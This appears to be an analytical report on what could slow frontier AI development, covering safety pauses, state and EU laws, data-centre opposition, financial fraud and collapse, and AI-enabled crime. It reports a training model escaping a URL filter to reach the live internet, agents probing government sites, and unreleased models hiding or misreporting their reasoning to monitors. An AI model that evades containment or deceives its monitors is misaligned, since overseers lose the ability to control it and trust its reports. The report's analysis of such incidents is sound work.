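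By the time of that report, on 11 September, OpenAI had launched Astra. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power to serve Astra's users.

The September pause began with a model that OpenAI was training to search the web using only a stored copy. On 20 September, the model reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would catch the model if it did. It stopped the training run and "subsequently decided to pause" all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wording suggests that some of the work stopped a few days after 20 September.

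OpenAI announced the wider pause just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI did not confirm this. President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). OpenAI expects to pause again when new problems appear.

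### How much time the pauses cost

The delay formula gives a rough figure for the August pause. It lasted 14 days and stopped only one kind of training, so suppose that OpenAI kept up half its normal progress and regained nothing afterwards. Then T is 14 days, r is 0.5 and c is zero:

D = 14 × (1 − 0.5) − 0 = 7 days

Progress of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about 0.3 points a week. Even if the August and September pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost 25 days, or about one point. In May, four points separated the best models of the top four American companies. The effect on the frontier was probably smaller still, because OpenAI's rivals could keep working.

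OpenAI's new safeguards may have delayed it as much as the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it watches. If it paid this surcharge on all its computing, a given budget would buy 1/1.2, or 83%, as much useful work. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so this would set OpenAI back by log 1.2 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.08 years, or about a month. The delay would happen only once, because a constant surcharge does not slow later growth. The actual delay should be shorter, since OpenAI does not monitor all its computing this way.

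The biggest uncertainty is the large training run that was still on hold in August. If OpenAI was counting on it for its next big advance, a delay of several months would matter far more than a two-week pause. The company said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

So far, incidents have changed how frontier AI is developed much more than how fast. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and Astra went on sale within five weeks of OpenAI's warning about it. In September, Amodei also described faster progress, which is hard to reconcile with a serious slowdown. Meanwhile, OpenAI moved its frontier training offline and built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that companies should have to document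 their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning.

Such conditions could slow the work later if every escape leads to more checks, much as new rules after each accident held back American reactors. But OpenAI writes its own requirements and can relax them if a rival pulls ahead.

### What the law can stop

American state laws on frontier AI let officials obtain information and impose fines, but not stop a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, as TensorFeed explains. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property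 damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A reportable incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over a model that injures one person.

In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied it. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI would spend on compute about every ten and a half minutes at its planned rate for 2026. California could bar Waymo from its freeways, but SB 53 doesn't let the state ban a language model.

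New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later dropped the ban on release and brought the act close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026.

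Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act to make a company reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can demand risk-reducing measures for a model with "systemic risk" if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. The act sets no minimum number of deaths, so the Commission could act before anyone was hurt. But Article 93 covers only models on the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and train its successor at home.

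US export controls have no fixed harm threshold either, and officials can impose them quickly, as they did in June. The June order was an "is informed" letter, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department require a licence from one company without first writing a rule for the whole industry. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The department could presumably send similar letters to every leading American developer on the same day. But export controls govern what foreigners receive, so a company could keep training models with American staff.

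Some members of Congress want more direct powers, and a page from Rep. Lieu's office describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements and concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

### Limits on data centres

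Opponents of data centres have stopped more building than any AI incident has. Local governments control land use, and residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, whether or not they have an opinion about superintelligence. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition for the security firm 10a Labs, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, more than the $64 billion in its entire previous study.

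These totals overstate the effect on computing power. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones that may still go ahead, and they count the full planned cost of sites that would have taken years to build. Some construction also moves elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many operators built across the border in Malaysia, and Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022.

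Broader bans have failed so far. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards, but it has not become law. Even if it had, developers could have kept training in existing buildings, fitted them with newer chips or built abroad.

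### Staff who doubt their models can be released

In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

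The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what thousands of employees think. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the September pause fits the sources' account, because it began when a model got past a barrier that OpenAI had relied on.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

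Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would make progress look slower from outside without necessarily slowing it, since the models could still help with research. It would also give voters and politicians less evidence of what AI can do, and so less reason to restrict it. Money might be a bigger constraint, because a company that could not sell its best model, or products based on it, would have to persuade investors to keep paying for even more expensive ones.

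A delay in training would be better evidence that fear has begun to affect the pace of development. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early stage of training a recent model to allow for more security. Mills does not report how long the delay lasted.

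## Fraud and financial collapse in the AI industry

Each generation of frontier models has needed more chips than the last, so investors could slow AI development by refusing to fund the next generation. An exposed fraud might persuade them to refuse. They might also refuse without any fraud if they came to believe that AI companies will never earn back what they are spending.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Together with Oracle, they have borrowed $326 billion this year, triple last year's total. Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and Amazon did so over the past 12 months.

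### How a fraud would reach AI research

Suppose a large AI company admits that it invented part of its revenue. It publishes corrected accounts and its share price collapses. Lenders demand higher interest from that company and others like it, because they can't tell which others have also invented revenue. Companies that rely on borrowed money then cancel orders for chips and data centres. A year or two later, developers have less computing power than they had planned, so they train fewer or smaller models.

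The damage can stop at any of these steps. A falling share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, and it matters mainly if the company needs to sell new shares, borrow, or pay its staff in stock. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, lost nearly $2 trillion in market value in the six weeks after its record on 6 October 2026, according to Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026) attributes more than $700 billion of losses to revelations about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November. Yet customers still wanted the chips. Within a week, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than analysts had expected (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this' as company looks to future*), and forecast that sales would grow by about 75% in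 its 2028 fiscal year. Fraud would be a harsher test because it would give investors reason to doubt a company's sales figures, which this scandal did not.

Higher borrowing costs do more direct harm. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing power to other companies, sold bonds in June that yielded 9.675%. By mid-October investors were demanding about 15%, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion. Refinancing all of that debt at the higher rate would cost about $1.9 billion more a year, although its loans fall due at different times and some are safer than others.

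CoreWeave's trouble involved no fraud, and it may not spread. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes the company as an early warning for AI investment. But *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026) lists several earlier warnings, including the arrival of a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek in 2025, after which share prices recovered and set new records.

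Computing contracts would also keep builders working for a while after investors lost enthusiasm, but only if the customer could still pay. Anthropic has committed to at least $518 billion of computing over about a decade and cannot cancel roughly 80% of it, according to Global Rift.

### Circular deals, ageing chips and a few large customers

*Circular financing* means that a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on that supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then buys $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but its cash has fallen by what the chips cost to make. In return, it has a stake in the developer. This is a good investment if the developer thrives, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker has given its chips away, and anyone who took its sales as evidence of demand was misled.

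Nvidia said in 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major buyer of its chips. AMD, a rival chipmaker, agreed to give OpenAI up to 10% of its own shares as part of a deal to sell it $78 billion of chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI, according to Minevich. Lenders like such guarantees, but if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia would have to cover the guaranteed payments while also losing a customer.

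The companies at the end of this chain lose money. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports calculations by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. He found an operating margin of 41% for makers of chips and equipment and −59% for companies that sell models and applications, so the second group spends $159 for every $100 of revenue. He concludes that investors are paying for the chipmakers' profits. His analysis is too pessimistic about Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a margin of about −4%. Most of its much larger net loss was an accounting charge that grew as the company became more valuable.

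A great deal of the AI industry's debt depends on a few customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and must build data centres before it can fulfil a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes a venture that borrowed about $27 billion to build Hyperion, a data centre for Meta in Louisiana. The venture has only $1.12 coming in for every $1 it owes. Meta can end its leases every four years, though it must then cover some of the loss if the site sells for too little. When the rating agency S&P turned negative on Meta, it did the same for the debt behind Hyperion and behind a second Meta site in Texas, so an investor who had bought both to spread the risk was still exposed to Meta.

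Chip depreciation gives accountants more room for judgement. A company that buys $300 billion of chips deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use them, at $50 billion a year for six years or $75 billion a year for four. The longer estimate therefore raises annual profit by $25 billion without increasing revenue. youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, puts the effect on the big cloud companies at tens of billions of dollars a year. Honest companies can disagree about how long chips last. In early 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

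### Start-ups, developers and suppliers

Prosecutors' AI fraud cases have mostly involved small companies. In November 2024 they charged the founder of AllHere, an education start-up, with inflating its finances to raise millions of dollars from investors (US Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). In April 2025 they accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when in fact workers in the Philippines and Romania did.

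Other accused fraudsters only exploited the demand for AI shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, alleges that some fund advisers took money for shares in companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX but never bought any (Oreskovic, 2026, *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true*). In a related case, the SEC accused two men of defrauding 35 people of $8.7 million. Anthropic raised more than 9,000 times as much when it sold shares to the public in November, so frauds on this scale are very unlikely to affect frontier research.

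A fraud at a leading developer would be far more serious. Investors would doubt the figures they had seen about demand for AI, and lenders would worry about unpaid bills. OpenAI, for example, has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years. Rivals would pick up some of what the fraudulent developer lost, as Waymo did after Cruise closed. That would limit the damage to frontier development as long as suppliers survived losing such a large customer.

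If Nvidia falsified its accounts, investors across the AI industry would react. But Nvidia would struggle to invent many of its sales, because customers can count the chips they receive. It would more likely misreport when sales took place or who really paid for them, and the chips would still work.

In October 2024 the auditor of Super Micro, which builds AI servers, resigned and said it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A board committee later reported no evidence of fraud, and a new auditor approved the accounts. Customers apparently needed the servers badly enough to tolerate the suspicion, since Super Micro's revenue rose from $15 billion in the fiscal year before the resignation to $22 billion in the next.

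### The Enron comparison

Critics have accused much bigger companies of resembling Enron, a Texas energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Fraud, however, requires a company to deliberately deceive investors about something that matters to them. OpenAI expects to make a profit in 2029 or 2030, when it would need annual revenue of almost $200 billion. If it earned half that, investors could lose enormous sums even if nobody had lied to them.

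Jim Chanos, an investor who made money by betting on Enron's collapse, thinks the AI boom is already producing more fraud. *Forget the golden age of fraud* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Chanos's view that fraud lags the financial cycle, because companies exaggerate to attract money while investors are excited. Chanos has a good record, but he did not call any leading AI developer a fraud, and investors who bet against a company's stock gain when others come to share their doubts.

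In *It's Giving Enron*, Karpf, a political scientist, compares AI companies to Enron because of their circular deals. He argues that Enron's complexity kept bankers from understanding it, and that the AI companies' deals are becoming similarly hard to follow. He accepts that none of them is necessarily fraudulent, but points out that Enron did not look like a fraud in 2000. That is a good reason for auditors to look closely, but it is very weak evidence against any one company, since most complicated deals are legal.

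In November 2025, Nvidia sent financial analysts a memo rejecting a widely read online post's comparison of its accounts to Enron's. The memo also responded to Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 mortgage crisis, who had criticised Nvidia's share buybacks and stock-based pay. TechSpot (2025) reports that Nvidia called Burry's figures inaccurate and said it did not hide debt in special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold particular assets or debts. Burry stood by his analysis.

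The Verge, a technology news site, had suggested that CoreWeave and similar companies might serve Nvidia in much the same way, by carrying risks that Nvidia would rather not carry itself. TechSpot notes, however, that these companies are legally independent and that Nvidia deals with them openly, whereas Enron lied about its business. A collapse could therefore come as less of a surprise, because lenders can already read about the guarantees and price the risk, though openness does not make the deals wise.

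On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said its main concern was accurate disclosure of important information, and that it would take enforcement action where companies failed to provide it. He did not accuse any company. The SEC has no special rule on AI disclosure, only staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal, according to EconoTimes (2026, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*), but it can still use the ordinary laws against misleading investors.

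### Enron, WorldCom, Theranos and FTX

Investment fell sharply around two of the best-known frauds of this century, but in both cases most of the fall in prices came first.

| Fraud | Investment before | Investment after | Recovery | Legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | About $120 billion of US telecom capital spending in 2000 | Under $60 billion in 2003 | Above $100 billion again in 2022 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 |
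| Theranos, 2015 | Over $700 million for Theranos, in all its funding rounds | Over $900 million for Grail, in one round in 2017 | No obvious fall | US rule on laboratory tests in 2024, overturned in 2025 |
| FTX, 2022 | About $30 billion of venture capital for crypto in 2022 | About $10 billion in 2023 | Still below $12 billion in 2024 | EU crypto rules in 2023, mostly agreed before the collapse |

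WorldCom, which ran telephone and internet networks, disclosed in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which let it spread them over many years. The total later grew to about $11 billion. Courts convicted senior executives of both WorldCom and Enron.

The frauds were exposed too late to have started the telecom bust. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had lost about 62% by the end of November 2001, days before Enron's bankruptcy, which was roughly four-fifths of its eventual fall. Telecom companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, often with borrowed money. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their equipment, an earlier version of circular financing, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

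FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 because it had secretly used billions of dollars of its customers' money. Bitcoin had already fallen from about $69,000 to $21,000, and it bottomed out near $16,000. Falling markets expose frauds because fraudulent companies can no longer raise new money to replace what is missing, which is consistent with Chanos's view. Much of the lost investment would therefore have disappeared even without FTX's collapse. Bitcoin regained its old peak in March 2024, well before venture capitalists resumed investing heavily in crypto.

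Theranos is the exception. In October 2015, when markets were fairly healthy, journalists reported that its blood-testing machines did not work as it claimed. Less than 18 months later, Grail, a start-up developing a blood test for cancer, raised more than $900 million. One deal does not show that the whole field escaped harm, and some honest diagnostics companies surely faced harder questions. But investors could easily treat Theranos as one bad company, which would be harder with a leading AI developer whose suppliers and rivals all depended on the same demand forecasts.

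The laws that followed these frauds mostly protected investors and customers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within five weeks of WorldCom's disclosure, using bills already under consideration in both chambers. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a new regulator for auditors, but it did not stop telecom companies from laying cable. A similar law after an AI fraud would make it harder to mislead shareholders but would still let companies train any model they could afford.

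The telecom bust also did little to stop the spread of the internet. Traffic kept growing quickly because so much unused fibre was in the ground, and WorldCom's network kept running throughout its bankruptcy. AI chips left over from a crash would be useful for less time, since fibre lasts for decades and chips become outdated within several years. A post in the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and staff, so a crash could slow it more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

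### A crash without fraud

Ma reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and interest and earn a 12% return. Schmedders cites Gartner's estimate that projected AI revenue falls $4.9 trillion short. Together these figures imply expected revenue of about $3.6 trillion, less than half of what the owners need. If this forecast is even roughly right, somebody will lose a lot of money, though forecasts of a technology that changes this fast deserve little trust.

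A big customer could start a crash without going bankrupt. If Meta merely announced lower spending, Schmedders argues, investors could mark down its suppliers' shares, the bonds that finance its data centres and private loans to companies such as CoreWeave all at once. Lenders would then hesitate to fund unrelated projects. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could cause "a protracted investment bust".

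Investors are already showing signs of caution. Investment in AI companies fell 57%, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, according to figures cited by Minevich. Pimco, a large bond investor, sold about half of its holdings in two big data centre financings. AI progress did not slow noticeably over those months. However, a few giant deals can distort quarterly totals, and most of the money that investors withhold today would have paid for chips that arrive next year or later.

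### A return to 2025 spending

Suppose a crash made the four big spenders cut their spending from $740 billion in 2026 to $410 billion in 2027, returning it to the 2025 level. That 45% cut would be about as large as the fall in spending over the whole telecom bust, but it would happen in a single year. The companies would still be adding computing power to their existing stock at the 2025 rate.

Their money would also buy more computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, so $410 billion in 2027 would buy 1.5², or 2.25, times as much as it did in 2025. The $740 billion budget for 2026 buys (740 ÷ 410) × 1.5, or about 2.7, times that 2025 amount. Cutting spending by 45% from its 2026 level would therefore reduce the computing power added in 2027 by only about 17%. The true reduction would be larger, because buildings and power equipment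 do not improve as fast as chips.

To turn this into a delay, call the computing power bought in 2025 one unit. If the total had been growing 3.75 times a year (1.5 from better chips and 2.5 from more spending), the companies owned about 1.4 units at the end of 2025. They would own about 4.1 a year later and 6.3 after the first year of the crash, so the total would grow 1.55 times instead of 3.75. If algorithms still made computing three times as productive each year, the share of normal progress that continued would be

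r = log(1.55 × 3) ÷ log(3.75 × 3) ≈ 0.64

and the delay would be 12 × (1 − 0.64), or a little over four months. Three years of spending at $410 billion would cost about 13 months.

This probably understates the loss, because scarcer chips would also slow work on algorithms. If that work slowed in proportion to the growth of computing power, r would be log 1.55 ÷ log 3.75, or about 0.33. The delay would then be eight months after one year and about two years after three years.

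Some of this delay would happen even without a crash. According to Pimco, analysts expect the five largest cloud companies to spend about $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. That is a rise of 26%, far below the 2.5-fold growth assumed here. If the four companies' spending would otherwise have grown by 26%, and algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, the first year of the crash would set AI back by less than three months.

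The example leaves out debt, which could force weaker companies to stop building altogether, and all the other buyers of chips. It also assumes that every leading developer survives. Analysts at the bank HSBC estimate that OpenAI's plans require about $207 billion more than it has secured, so it could run out of money while Google kept training.

### Published estimates of the delay

Published estimates mostly describe a gradual slowdown rather than a crash. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of this task length. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

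Four years is a much longer delay than in the worked example, largely because the model covers a slowdown of many years and ties algorithmic progress to computing power. The model also rules out the possibility that AI improves itself quickly through better software alone, which is harder to dismiss now that AI helps build its successors.

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that if an AI bubble burst, the computing power behind the best models in 2031 could be as little as a third of an optimistic projection. Computing power in that projection grows roughly threefold a year, so the loss would be at most about a year's growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers, says that disappointing revenue could lead companies to cut investment sharply, after which gains would depend more on better algorithms.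 It does not estimate how long the delay would be.

Growth may slow even if investors never panic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that cautious investors prefer to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for more. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build, so investors wait longer to see the returns from each stage. An observer could easily mistake the resulting slowdown for the effect of a crash.

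Catching up after a crash would be harder than after a legal pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows mathematically that a developer can pass later milestones faster after a pause if its computing power has kept growing in the meantime. A crash slows the purchase of that computing power, so developers would have less of it when funding returned. Developers would still benefit from cheaper chips and from bankrupt companies' data centres, which new owners could buy at a discount.

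### Who might step in

The biggest technology companies could keep building without lenders for some time. Pimco estimates that capital expenditure will consume about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. As a group, they could pay for it from their own cash flow, though little would remain for dividends or share buybacks. If they cut spending to the 2025 level, they would do so more by choice than necessity. However, some of their cash flow comes from renting computing power to AI developers, and would disappear if those developers failed.

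Google and Amazon have an extra reason to rescue Anthropic, because both own part of it and expect it to spend more than $100 billion on their services. They could lend it money, accept late payment or try to buy more of it. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. A rescue might leave fewer independent developers, but it would keep the chips in use and the researchers at work.

The US government has given conflicting indications of whether it would rescue AI developers. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other American developers would take the place of any that failed. That reasoning applies much better to the collapse of one company than to a crash that hits them all. Three months earlier, the same administration had taken a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel. Karpf expects bailouts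 if the industry collapses. The government could also help less openly, by buying computing power for the armed forces or guaranteeing loans for power stations.

Competition with China would strengthen the case for a rescue. Chinese developers do not depend on American lenders, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term from an American crash. A president who has refused to slow AI development for fear of losing to China would find it hard to let bankruptcies slow it.

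## Fraud, cyberattacks and terrorism carried out with AI

Unlike a crash, which would lose AI developers money, a terrible crime committed with AI could lead governments to stop them from continuing. Criminals and hostile governments already use AI to steal and to break into computers, and many people fear that terrorists will use it to kill. Voters might respond by demanding limits on AI, or they might demand stricter banks, tougher policing or more AI for defence. Governments have so far mostly chosen measures of the second kind.

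### Fraud losses and forecasts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The average complaint involved a loss of $20,699, which is a disaster for many families. But the complaints, just over a million in total, came in on different days from different places, and most never made the news. The losses come to about $60 per US resident.

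As far as anyone can measure, AI plays a part in only a small share of this. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of the total. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, mostly because so many involved investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams, the average loss was only 22% higher when the victim mentioned AI.

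The true share is probably higher, because the FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crime and estimated 2025 losses at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate seems to be a scaled-up version of the FBI's figures and adds little evidence about how much fraud depends on AI.

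Experts expect losses to keep growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an expert survey from May and June 2026. The median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant. If AI matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the forecast was $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

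These forecasts are below the recent trend. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach $86 billion in 2031. The slow-progress forecast implies growth of 14% a year, and the rapid-progress forecast implies 22%. The experts may expect banks and police to get better at stopping fraud, or they may be too optimistic.

Even under the higher forecast, the bill for the AI industry would be small. If a court made AI companies pay the entire $24 billion difference between the two scenarios, they would owe about 3% of the $740 billion that the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Investors would complain, but they would not stop funding new models for that reason alone.

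### Who took the blame for the Binance theft

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft was seven times the total AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Accounts of the theft mentioned AI almost from the start, but most of the blame went elsewhere.

The FBI blamed North Korea within days, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI named a hacking group called TraderTraitor and asked cryptocurrency companies to block transactions with the stolen money. The companies froze about $3 billion of it. The accusation was easy to believe because the FBI had already tied the same group to a $1.4 billion theft from another exchange in 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes almost 90% of this year's losses from cryptocurrency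 hacks to North Korea.

Some of the blame also fell on Binance and its customers. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's laptop and later found other points of entry. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees for "vibe coding", or asking an AI to write software from instructions in ordinary language. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, suggested that customers' own security would have affected whether thieves targeted them (Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

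Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*), though he has an obvious interest in making them sound formidable. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, also expects AI to make such thefts worse. But Binance responded by investing more in AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, so the theft's main effect on the AI industry may have been to increase demand slightly.

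### Why fraud leads to duties on banks and platforms

Governments that want to reduce fraud look for companies that can stop further payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into transferring money to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Australia passed a law in 2025 that lets ministers impose duties on banks, phone companies and social media platforms, with fines that can exceed A$50 million.

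American officials have also responded to AI fraud by regulating how AI is used. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls to New Hampshire voters. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. Neither step required anyone to decide whether the company that built the voice model should stop developing it.

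This makes practical sense. A bank can see a suspicious payment, knows at least one of the account holders and already answers to a regulator. An AI developer sees only a request for text or a voice, which may look just like an honest customer's. Fraud is also an old crime that doesn't require AI. Victims lost almost $20 billion in 2025 in cases where they did not mention AI.

A halt would be a particularly poor remedy for fraud, because criminals would keep the models they already use. Fraud may still hurt developers politically by adding to a general dislike of AI. But people have time to get used to losses that grow by about 20% a year, and there is no single day on which Congress has to act.

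### A disabling cyberattack

An attack that cuts off fuel, electricity or hospital care gets attention much faster. Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down in May 2021 after a cyberattack, causing queues for petrol. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, and the pipeline was running again within a week. The FBI named the criminal group responsible, DarkSide, three days after the shutdown began.

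The government quickly imposed new duties on pipeline companies. Before the end of May, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports, ordered operators to report cyberattacks. It added specific security requirements in July. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that will require companies running critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. Officials could reasonably expect those companies to protect themselves better, but they had no way to reach DarkSide.

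If a similar attack happened today, investigators would have to work out whether the attackers used AI, which model they used and whether they would have failed without it. The last question is the hardest to answer and matters most to the case against frontier developers. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and months later nobody had confirmed whether AI had contributed. As more hackers use AI routinely, the public may also become less interested in whether an attack involved it.

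Clearly tracing an attack to a frontier model is not enough to make governments limit training. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had found the evidence itself, so no long investigation was needed. It publicly defended continuing to release such models, arguing that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. No government restricted training in response.

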